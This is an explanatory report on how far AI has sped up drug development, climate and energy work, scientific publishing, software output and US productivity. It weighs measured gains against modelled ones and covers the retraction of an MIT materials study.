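The first AI-designed drug to enter human trials was DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Exscientia and a Japanese partner finished the early research in less than 12 months, compared with an industry average of about 4.5 years, but dropped the drug after Phase 1 even though it appeared safe. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that companies also drop drugs because of competition or a change in strategy, so a cancelled programme doesn't always mean that the AI designed a bad molecule.

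Some well-funded efforts have been slow to reach patients. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind and uses its protein research, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026. Its head, Demis Hassabis, had predicted human trials by the end of 2025 and later moved the date to the end of 2026. As of the end of July 2026, the company had not named a drug.

### Choosing the right target

Phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body handles it. Phase 2 is the first serious test of whether acting on the target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* uses this difference to explain the pattern in the success rates. AI has become good at designing molecules, but it isn't yet much better than people at identifying which targets matter, and even a perfectly designed drug fails if the protein it blocks has little to do with the disease.

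This explanation fits how companies use AI. Roland found that the largest share of the AI programmes IQVIA studied used AI to design molecules, typically for a known target, and a smaller share used it to find the target. The explanation also fits the leading drugs. Lirafugratinib improves on earlier drugs that block FGFR2 along with related proteins. Zasocitinib blocks the same protein as deucravacitinib, an approved psoriasis drug, and GB-0895 acts on the same target as an approved asthma antibody. Better molecules for known targets can help patients a lot, but they don't show that AI can find the cause of a disease nobody understands. Among the drugs in Phase 3, rentosertib is the best test of that because, according to the doctor leading its trial, nobody had previously linked its target, TNIK, to fibrosis.

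The explanation is plausible, but small samples alone could produce the pattern. If the true Phase 2 success rate for AI-designed drugs were 45%, as Oliver Wyman's figure suggests, AI would already be improving the choice of targets or making molecules that work better in patients.

Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners, an investment firm, told Primack and Rychlewski that more data about cells and populations would let AI "fundamentally disrupt the industry", though he also wants faster regulation. According to the article, much of the present difficulty is that some sets of cell data are too small and most are too messy for AI to learn from. Derek Lowe, who writes about the drug industry, doubts that anybody knows how to clean them up. Verge's VRG50635 failed even though the company had built its platform around human tissue, and data from people should be a better guide than data from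 animals.

Predicting which drugs will fail may be easier than understanding a disease, and it could still help a great deal. Suppose that 100 drugs are ready for Phase 2, that 29 of them would succeed, and that a model keeps 80% of the good ones and rejects 60% of the bad ones. About 23 good drugs and 28 bad ones go forward, so the success rate rises from 29% to 45% with about half as many trials. Six good drugs are never tested, but this matters less if AI can supply many more candidates.

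Existing models may not be good enough for this. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reviews several, including PrOCTOR, which predicts whether a drug will be toxic and scores 0.83 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another, HINT, predicts trial outcomes and does worst in Phase 2, where it scores 0.62 out of 1, compared with 0.85 in Phase 3. The scores aren't strictly comparable between phases, but they suggest that Phase 2 results are hard for AI to predict too. Models trained on past trials may also be least useful for new kinds of drug target.

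### Faster trials

Even if AI can't choose better targets, companies and regulators could find out sooner whether a target is right. But Roland reports that development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade, because trials took longer, partly due to slow enrolment, and companies left longer gaps between trials.

Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial is planned to take nearly 38 months, but each patient takes the drug for only 12. That leaves about 25 months to enrol 320 patients, so each of the 47 centres needs to enrol only one patient every 16 weeks or so. Better organisation could speed up enrolment and save up to two years without weakening the evidence, although patients with this disease are fairly rare.

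AI could help find patients for trials by searching medical records, but the early evidence is mixed. Heffernan reports that in a randomised test with the charts of 355 cancer patients, research staff judged eligibility more accurately with a language model than without one (76.5% against 71.1%), but took about 37 minutes per chart either way. Salehizadeh expects AI to help mainly with statistics and paperwork, not with negotiating contracts or enrolling patients at hundreds of hospitals. Staff at those hospitals would have to change how they work, and a better drug design doesn't give them a reason to.

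Trials can also use patients more efficiently. In an adaptive trial, researchers change the plan as results come in, for example by dropping a dose that isn't working. In *AI for early-phase clinical trials*, Vibert describes an American project called ADAPT that would adjust cancer patients' treatment as their tumours evolve. Vibert suggests that AI might eventually make some of those decisions, but says researchers first need to test such systems on new patients, not just old records.

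Drugs that work much better would shorten trials most, as Amodei argues. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a trial of a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. The approval of lirafugratinib after a trial with only 116 patients supports his argument. But even if rentosertib worked extremely well and its trial enrolled every patient in a day, researchers would still need months to see whether the benefit lasted. A few months of good results were not enough for REC-994. Amodei allows about a year of delay per drug. For a disease like the one rentosertib is meant to treat, the year of treatment in Phase 3 would use all of it, leaving no time for Phases 1 and 2 or the regulator's review.

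## AI in energy and climate: measured savings and modelled ones

AI companies also say that their systems could help stop climate change. Many of their figures can't be compared directly, because some are savings that engineers measured after installing AI and others are savings that analysts calculated by assuming that many people will adopt it. The measured savings are mostly small, and all the very large ones are modelled. AI also uses electricity, which adds to emissions now.

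### Savings in operation

Cooling is one of the best-tested uses. In 2016, DeepMind used a neural network to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in a working Google data centre. Engineers switched the recommendations on and off, and cooling used up to 40% less energy when they were on. DeepMind later tested a similar system at two commercial sites, where it saved 9% and 13% compared with the existing controllers. These lower figures are probably a better guide to ordinary buildings. The International Energy Agency's *AI and climate change* gives a similar saving, around 10%, for optimised heating and air conditioning.

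Contrails, the clouds that form behind aircraft, trap heat and cause roughly 35% of aviation's warming, according to Google's *AI for sustainability*. In 2023, American Airlines pilots flew 70 test flights using AI predictions of where contrails would form, so they could fly above or below those areas. Satellite images showed that these flights produced 54% fewer contrails than flights without the predictions. The flights that avoided contrails burned about 2% more fuel. Because few flights use the method, Google estimates from a model that the warming it avoided in 2025 was equivalent to only about 3,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

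Google also recommends better timings for traffic lights. To estimate the effect, it records how vehicles move through a junction for at least three weeks before and three weeks after the change, and converts the difference into fuel. It estimates that the changes saved about 13,000 tonnes in 2025 across roughly 540 junctions, most of which joined that year. This is better evidence than a forecast, but traffic can change for other reasons within a few weeks. Comparing these junctions with similar ones that kept their old timings would help to rule out those other causes.

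Google estimates that nine of its products helped people avoid 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, but nobody has independently verified the figure. Four of the products, which deal with traffic lights, contrails, fuel-efficient routes and rooftop solar planning, account for only about 4.3 million tonnes. The rest comes from the other five, which include Nest thermostats and Waymo's self-driving cars.

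The savings attributable to the solar tool depend heavily on what building owners would have done without it. Google counts buildings whose owners got a permit for solar panels within six months of someone looking up the roof, and credits the tool with helping to avoid all the emissions those panels prevent. But installers often look up a roof because the owner already wants panels. Many of the panels would have been installed anyway, so the tool's own contribution could be a small fraction of the 1.3 million tonnes Google reports.

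### AI weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is the clearest success for AI in this field, though it mainly helps people cope with the climate and does little to cut emissions.

A conventional forecast starts with measurements from satellites, balloons and weather stations. A supercomputer divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them, a few minutes at a time. An AI model instead learns from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes over several hours. To forecast ten days ahead, it repeats that step, starting each time from its previous prediction.

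In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based weather model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 measures. These covered different weather variables, altitudes and forecast lengths. GraphCast made a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on a single specialised chip.

Forecasters also estimate how likely each outcome is by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. DeepMind's GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97% of 1,320 measures in 2024 and took eight minutes to produce each 15-day forecast.

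Weather services now use AI models every day. ECMWF began running its own, AIFS, in February 2025. It reports that AIFS is up to 20% more accurate than its physics-based model on some measures and uses about a thousand times less energy per forecast. The US weather agency introduced an AI model in December 2025 that needs 0.3% of the computing power of its conventional equivalent, but its first version was worse at predicting how strong tropical cyclones would become.

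AI weather models still depend on physics-based ones. They learn from reconstructions of past weather that combine measurements with a physical model, and weather services mostly use physical models to estimate a forecast's starting conditions. AI can also struggle with weather unlike anything in its training data. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that ECMWF's physics-based model predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than leading AI models. This is a serious weakness, because record-breaking weather matters most to people in danger and climate change makes record heat more common.

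The largest test of whether such forecasts reach the people who need them took place in India. Farmers there who sow after the first rain can lose their seed if a dry spell follows. In summer 2025, the agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers forecasts of the monsoon's arrival up to four weeks ahead, with weekly updates by text message, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*.

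Researchers chose among AI models by testing how well they predicted the start of the monsoon, as Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) describe in *Decision-oriented benchmarking of AI weather models for subseasonal monsoon onset forecasts*. The final system blended two models, neither of which was designed for the task. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) explains that developers typically train such models to reduce average errors worldwide over periods of less than a day, using rainfall data with known flaws. Some of the models could still predict the monsoon's arrival.

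Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* reports that the system correctly predicted a 20-day pause in the monsoon's progress north. The tests on earlier years are stronger evidence of accuracy, because Precision Development took part in the programme and one good prediction could be luck.

Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* reports that between 31% and 52% of farmers changed their planting decisions, such as when to sow or which crop to grow. That farmers used the forecasts does not necessarily mean they earned more. In an earlier randomised experiment in 250 villages in the state of Telangana, farmers who received a forecast a month ahead adjusted how much they planted and spent, and the University of Chicago reports substantial savings and avoided losses. Those forecasts did not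 come from the AI models used in 2025, so the experiment supports the value of early forecasts in general.

In *Operational benchmarking of AI and NWP models for false monsoon onset prediction*, Gupta, Aitken and colleagues (2026) tested AI and physics-based models on false starts, when rain arrives and then stops. When the forecasts gave a high probability of a false start, one occurred consistently less often than predicted. For 2026, the government planned to add an Indian research institute's physics-based models, which had also predicted the monsoon's local arrival well.

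This case went quickly from research to use because few steps could hold it up. A forecast needs no factory or clinical trial, and a text message costs very little to send. Most ways of cutting emissions, by contrast, require somebody to build or replace something.

### Modelled savings

The IEA estimated in 2025 that wide use of existing AI applications could avoid 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. This is around 5% of energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). The applications include running industrial processes more smoothly, choosing better driving routes and controlling heating better. The estimate excludes any breakthroughs AI might help scientists make.

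The IEA's estimate is a calculation of what could happen if AI were widely adopted, not a forecast. The agency wrote that there was "no momentum" that could ensure such adoption, and that the total effect might be marginal without it. In a later survey, energy companies told the agency that a lack of digital skills was their biggest barrier. Many also have fragmented data or equipment that isn't connected to a computer.

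Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) reach a much larger figure in *Green and intelligent*. They estimate that AI could reduce emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in just three sectors:

| Sector | What they assume AI does | Saving in 2035, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Raises the output of solar and wind plants by up to 20% through better grid management | 1.8 |
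| Meat and dairy | Makes alternative proteins tastier and, in the most ambitious scenario, as cheap as meat | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Encourages vehicle sharing, finds cheaper batteries and picks better sites for chargers | 0.5–0.6 |

More than half of the top estimate comes from people eating less meat and dairy. Stern and colleagues expect alternative proteins to have 8–14% of the market in 2035 without AI, and 27–50% in their most ambitious scenario. They rate each product's price, appeal and availability on a five-point scale, then convert the ratings into market shares using the history of similar technologies. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much they think AI would improve each rating. AI could well find a protein with a better texture, but persuading people to replace up to half of their meat and dairy within a decade would be harder.

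The 20% figure for electricity also looks optimistic. AI can't increase the sunlight available to solar plants, but it can help a grid use power that would otherwise be wasted. In most large markets, grid operators have been discarding only a few per cent of solar and wind output, which is far too little for a 20% increase on most grids today. That share is rising as countries build more plants, so better management will become more valuable.

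Neither estimate subtracts the rebound effect, which occurs when a service becomes cheaper or easier and people use more of it. The IEA's example is self-driving cars that tempt passengers away from buses and trains. A simple formula shows how much this could matter:

Net saving = a × S × (1 − r) − D

Here S is the modelled saving, a is the share of the assumed adoption that happens, r is the share of the saving that rebound cancels, and D is the emissions from data centres. The IEA expects data centres to emit around 350 million tonnes in 2035. With a saving of 1,400 million tonnes, AI cuts emissions overall if a × (1 − r) is more than a quarter. If half of the adoption happens and rebound cancels half of the saving, the net benefit is zero. This calculation slightly overstates AI's emissions, because data centres also do other work.

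### Electricity for data centres

The IEA's energy figures allow a similar comparison. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026), the agency estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules (about 3,600 terawatt-hours, or TWh) by 2035, or 3% of the energy consumers use worldwide. Its latest projection, from November, is that data centres will use 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

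| | Year | Energy, TWh | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's electricity use | 2025 | 43 | Company report |
| All data centres | 2025 | 485 | Estimate |
| All data centres | 2030 | 1,000 | Projection |
| Extra energy demand if AI speeds up economic growth | 2035 | About 1,200–4,800 | Modelled |
| Savings from wider use of AI | 2035 | About 3,600 | Modelled, if companies overcome the barriers |

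The last two rows cover all forms of energy, while the others cover only electricity. The range for economic growth is a rough conversion of the IEA's estimate that AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4%. Towards the top of that range, extra growth alone would cancel the modelled saving. People would be richer, and the extra energy could be clean, but efficiency gains alone would not reduce emissions.

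AI is also becoming more efficient, but people use it for more demanding work. The energy needed for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. Making videos or running agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. Google's electricity use rose from 31 TWh in 2024 to 43 TWh in 2025, its biggest increase ever according to Joshi's *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat* (2026). Google's emissions rose more than 18% that year and Amazon's more than 16%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI race weakens climate pledges at Google, Amazon*.

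The effect on the climate depends on where the power comes from. By 2030, gas should supply about 60% of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States, and coal about half in China. Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports that the IEA expects data-centre emissions to rise by 70% by then, though they would still be a small part of the world total. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts the annual growth in solar output alone at about 600 TWh, which is more than data centres are likely to add to electricity demand in the five years to 2030. But solar power used by a data centre can't replace coal elsewhere.

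### Fusion, batteries and catalysts

AI might do more for the climate by helping to invent new energy sources, a possibility the IEA's estimate leaves out. Fusion, the process that powers the sun, releases energy by joining light atoms. The most common reactor design is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their nuclei. The plasma moves and changes shape within thousandths of a second, and if it touches the wall it cools and can damage the machine.

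In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained an AI controller in a simulator, then let it run a real tokamak in Lausanne. It adjusted 19 magnetic coils at once and held the plasma in several shapes, including one with two separate plasmas. In 2024, a team led by Princeton researchers used AI at a tokamak in San Diego to predict a type of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and change the settings in time to avoid it.

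DeepMind also works with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company that planned to switch on a tokamak called SPARC in 2027. DeepMind's simulator, TORAX, calculates how heat and electric current would spread through SPARC's plasma. Engineers can use it to run very many virtual experiments and test a plan before they use the real machine. This should save expensive machine time if the simulation resembles the real plasma closely enough.

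AI can help directly with controlling the plasma, because the obstacle there is a lack of knowledge, but solving that problem would leave most of the other work on a fusion power plant still to do. The plant needs walls that survive years of bombardment by fast neutrons, and no existing facility can fully reproduce those conditions for testing. Most designs also need tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that the plant would have to make from lithium, and nobody has yet done this at the necessary scale. Like any new reactor, the plant would then need licensing, construction and a grid connection.

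In 2024, Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used AI and physical simulation to narrow 32 million candidate battery materials to 18 in about 80 hours. They made one of the 18 and used it to build a working prototype battery with up to 70% less lithium in the part that carries charge between the electrodes. A manufacturer would still need to know whether the battery survives thousands of charges and whether a factory can make it cheaply. The history of GNoME's predicted crystals is a reason not to count candidate materials alone as progress.

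Catalysts speed up chemical reactions, such as splitting water to make hydrogen. In the Open Catalyst project, researchers from Meta and several universities combined AI calculations for about 20,000 materials with hundreds of laboratory tests. Their model identified platinum as one of the best catalysts for making hydrogen, although they had not tested any platinum. This was a good check on the method, but chemists already knew about platinum and need a much cheaper catalyst that lasts as long.

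### The dispute over company claims

In February 2026, two environmental groups published *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), a critique they had commissioned from the energy analyst Ketan Joshi. He collected 154 claims about AI's climate benefits from eight sources, including company reports, the IEA and the paper by Stern and colleagues. Of these claims, 26% cited published academic work, 29% cited company publications, and 36% cited nothing.

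Some of the evidence was very weak. Google had repeated a claim that AI could cut world emissions by 5–10% by 2030. Joshi traced it to a 2021 blog post in which BCG, a consulting firm, extrapolated from its experience with clients. The IEA said AI could prevent up to half of building material waste, and cited the website of a company that estimates construction costs. The site gave no data.

Joshi also found that 97% of the claims concerned "traditional" AI, such as systems that make predictions or recognise images, while chatbots and other consumer tools drive most of the growth in energy use. He found no case in which a consumer chatbot had led to a substantial, verified cut in emissions. His definition exaggerates the contrast, because he counted specialised uses of language models as traditional. But his main point is sound, because a power company can forecast wind output with a small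 model without anyone building a larger chatbot.

Google replied that its estimates follow scientific methods and transparent reporting principles. Microsoft declined to comment and the IEA did not respond, according to National Herald's *Report questions Big Tech claims that AI can help fight climate change*. Google publishes its methods in some detail, so outsiders can tell that its solar figure counts every panel.

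Joshi goes too far when he concludes that claims of a net benefit have no credible basis. He counted written claims and deliberately left out the models that produce the totals in billions of tonnes. A claim without a citation may be true, and counting claims gives a minor one the same weight as one worth a billion tonnes. His results justify distrust of the companies' figures, but they don't show that the true benefit is smaller than the harm.

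The IEA's modelled savings come from applications that already exist, so they give almost no reason to build a much more capable system. A climate argument for superhuman AI has to rest on inventions it might make, such as cheap fusion or better batteries, or on the hope that it could speed up construction and politics.

### Which obstacles are shortages of knowledge?

The world already knows how to cut most emissions. The head of the IEA writes in the *World Energy Outlook* (2025) that the options for cutting emissions substantially are "well understood" and often cost-effective. Stern and colleagues are more hopeful about research, partly because they expect almost half of the cuts needed for net zero to come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. That was the IEA's figure in 2021, but by 2023 the agency had lowered it to about 35% because several technologies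 had reached the market.

| Problem | What is mainly missing | How AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting solar and wind plants | Power lines, permits and flexible rules | Fit more power through existing lines |
| Methane leaks from oil and gas | A strong enough reason to repair them | Find leaks sooner with satellites |
| Contrails | A reason for airlines to pay for extra fuel | Predict where contrails will form |
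| Clean steel and cement | Cheaper processes, and money for new plants | Find better materials and save fuel |
| Fusion power | Knowledge first, then construction | Control the plasma and plan experiments |

These obstacles combine in electricity grids. Projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts, including solar plants, batteries and data centres, are waiting for a grid connection, according to WAM's *IEA: Global electricity demand to surge by 2030* (2026). Better grid technology and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of them connect soon. AI could provide part of that technology, for instance by calculating how much power a line can safely carry in the day's wind and temperature. The IEA estimates that existing AI applications could free up 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity worldwide. But grid operators would need permission to rely on those calculations, and new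 lines would still need land, transformers and the agreement of nearby residents.

Better technology can weaken political obstacles too. Solar power spread quickly once it became cheap, including in places where voters care little about the climate. If AI made batteries or clean steel cheaper than the polluting alternatives, governments would have less need to force companies to switch. This is probably the best climate argument for faster research. But steelworks and power stations last for decades, and owners rarely close a working plant just because a new one would be somewhat cheaper to run.

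## What statistics on science and software output show

If AI were already speeding up research in general, the effect should start to show in totals such as the number of findings, the amount of finished software and output per hour of work. Counts of papers and code have risen sharply, but measures closer to a benefit, such as how much people use new software, have changed much less.

### Scientists who use AI

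*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excluded computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI instead of using it.

The researchers trained a language model called BERT to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts, using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. Experts labelled 1,320 papers by hand as a check. BERT scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of flagged papers that really used AI with the share of AI papers that it found. It identified about 311,000 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. BERT would usually miss a paper that used AI without mentioning it in the title or abstract.

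Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

However, the AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues mapped each paper as a point, with papers on similar topics close together, and found that batches of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower area than batches of non-AI papers. Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less than papers that built on the same non-AI paper, which suggests that more people are working on similar problems while paying little attention to each other's work.

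The narrowing seems to happen mainly because scientists use AI where they already have plenty of data. This could be a problem for poorly understood diseases, which often lack good data. But the study doesn't show that science as a whole has become narrower, because it compares AI papers with other papers rather than science before and after AI, and fewer than 1% of the papers used AI.

The threefold difference in output also can't be attributed entirely to AI, because productive scientists with well-funded laboratories may be more likely to try it. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they concede that they can't fully establish the cause.

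The way the career data define an AI user also creates a bias. A scientist counts as one after publishing at least one AI paper, and people who write more papers have more chances to do so. If AI papers were scattered among scientists at random, at the average rate of 0.75%, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 20% chance of counting as an AI user, and one with three papers would have a 2% chance. AI users would then appear more productive even if AI had no effect on productivity.

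### More papers, and more work for reviewers

Most of those 41.3 million papers appeared before chatbots existed. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied newer tools in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2018 to mid-2024. Once an author's abstracts began to look partly AI-written, the author posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the preprint site. The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names, which makes sense if AI saves the most time for people writing in a second language.

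This result has a similar weakness. Kusumegi and colleagues date an author's adoption of AI from the first abstract that looks AI-written, which is more likely to appear in a month when the author posts many papers. Contaldi (2026) reports in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* that critics found the method produces an apparent gain even with fake adoption dates.

Contaldi avoids the problem of detecting AI by counting every paper posted on arXiv, the main preprint website for physics, mathematics and computer science. Submissions had grown by about 9% a year for three decades, and they reached a record 40,363 in September 2026. Outside computer science, growth stayed normal from 2022 to 2025, when people mostly used AI as a chatbot. It jumped between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after companies released agents that could do long tasks alone. Since then, submissions outside computer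 science have been 17% above trend.

Submissions grew most in mathematics, where they rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later, excluding papers also listed under computer science. About two-thirds of the increase came from a larger number of authors. The number of single-author papers rose by 70%. Contaldi's own paper has one author, and an AI agent collected the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft.

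Output grew less in fields that depend on experiments. In theoretical particle physics, growth rose from 4% in 2025 to 22% in 2026, while in experimental particle physics it fell from 14% to 11%. Researchers in quantitative biology posted fewer papers than the year before. One would expect this pattern if AI speeds up reasoning and writing but not laboratory work. The evidence that AI caused the jump is still circumstantial, and in the one available survey mathematicians were the least likely to use a popular AI agent.

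A count of papers also can't show how many contain something worth knowing. Some of the extra mathematics is probably good, given what AI can now prove. But arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month from October 1, citing a rise in thin, fragmented and machine-written papers.

Evidence of poor quality is clearer in medical research. Researchers can download data from NHANES, a large American health survey, and test whether almost any factor is correlated with almost any disease. The publication rate of papers that do this was steady for nearly a decade, then rose about 47-fold around when chatbots became common, according to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026). Hundreds of these papers tested a factor and disease that other researchers had already tested together.

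Bad papers have also become harder to spot. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Editors can no longer use good writing as a rough sign of careful work.

Reviewers have to read all these papers, and their workload was growing before chatbots. *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (2026) reports that publishing volume rose by about 47% between 2016 and 2022. The problem has since become worse in some fields. *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (2026) quotes a complaint by the organisers of CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers, about a "collapse in reviewer recruitment".

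AI may also help with reviewing. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) surveyed 1,486 reviewers and organisers after ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Those who had used AI generally said it saved time and improved their reviews. But such self-reports can be badly wrong, as they were in METR's first trial.

### Code written and software released

Software is a good early case because programmers adopted AI sooner than most people and computers record each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using AI with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users when that developer started might have been using AI privately.

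The gains shrank at almost every step towards a finished product. These are the combined effects of AI that completes lines of code, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone:

| What developers produced | Amount compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
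| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a version of the weak-link model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. Suppose that the two inputs count equally and that human effort stays the same. If the earlier stage produces x times as much, the next stage produces this many times as much:

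(½ × x^−3 + ½)^(−1/3)

Twice as much code then leads to 21% more output at the next stage, and unlimited code leads to only 26% more. Most of the extra code is held up until someone reviews it. In practice, agents also help with some of the later stages, which is probably why pull requests rose so much.

Software has to be used before it benefits anyone. Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen moderately overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which could be improving.

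Companies can get past a bottleneck by changing how they work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured by accepted pull requests, within a year. Developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

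He and colleagues tested whether developers had gamed the target. The typical pull request got larger, so developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But not all of the doubling was due to AI. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month and estimate that AI raised output by about 46%. Two stricter methods give gains of only 14% to 18%, and neither is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

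Review was the bottleneck here too. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It coped mainly by having AI do more of the checking. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of pull requests that developers later undid did not rise.

This is encouraging because it suggests that a company can ease a bottleneck without an obvious fall in quality. But reverts only reflect mistakes that somebody notices, and nobody measured whether customers got a better product. A drug company couldn't make the same change by itself, since it needs a regulator's agreement to replace part of a clinical trial.

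### The materials study that MIT disowned

A November 2024 paper seemed to answer the question these statistics leave open. In it, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described what happened when an American company with more than 1,000 researchers introduced an AI tool for designing materials. According to The Decoder, he claimed that teams with AI discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations.

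Few other studies had claimed to follow AI's effect from discovery to product. The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic covered the paper, Futurism reports. The European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress both cited it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, MIT economists thanked in the paper, came to doubt it and alerted the university. After a confidential review, MIT announced in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the "provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the research. According to MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), the university asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn, and the author was no longer at MIT. Privacy laws prevented MIT from publishing the review's findings.

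Without this paper, there is much less evidence that AI makes a whole research laboratory more productive. Its loss doesn't show that AI fails to do so, but any forecast or policy paper that relied on the 44% figure needs other evidence. The numbers may have been easy to believe because many economists expected a large gain in discoveries and a smaller one in products.

Outsiders also could not check data from an unnamed company. The study by He and colleagues has the same limitation, although researchers from more than one university worked on it. The study by Demirer and colleagues is easier to check because much of its data comes from public GitHub records.

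### National productivity

Labour productivity is the value of what an economy produces per hour of work. It would capture AI's effects across all industries, along with everything else that affects output. The newest American figures, published on November 5, come from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) and, for 2024 and 2025, Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026):

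| Period | Productivity growth, % a year |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5 |
| Since the end of 2019 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 2.3 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026, as an annual rate | 3.6 |

Growth has clearly been faster than in the 2010s. But the timing doesn't fit AI very well as an explanation, because growth was higher in 2024 than over the past year, when AI was much better and more widely used. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that the pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI. They did most of their analysis in June.

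Comparisons between industries suggest a slightly larger role for AI. The Dallas Fed finds that productivity has grown faster in industries whose work is more exposed to AI. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find a similar link with actual AI use, but calculate that it explains little of the national change. The link may not be causal, because technology companies adopted AI early and were also growing fast for other reasons.

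A modest effect of AI on productivity would be almost impossible to see in national statistics. About 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. If AI saved each of them 2% of their working time, and they used that time to produce more, national productivity would be about 0.8% higher, or less than 0.3 percentage points a year if spread over three years. By comparison, the government has just revised its figure for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%.

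Estimates of productivity growth also depend on the method used. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and machines harder in good times. By that measure, productivity grew only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025, though the government has since revised its figures for that year upward.

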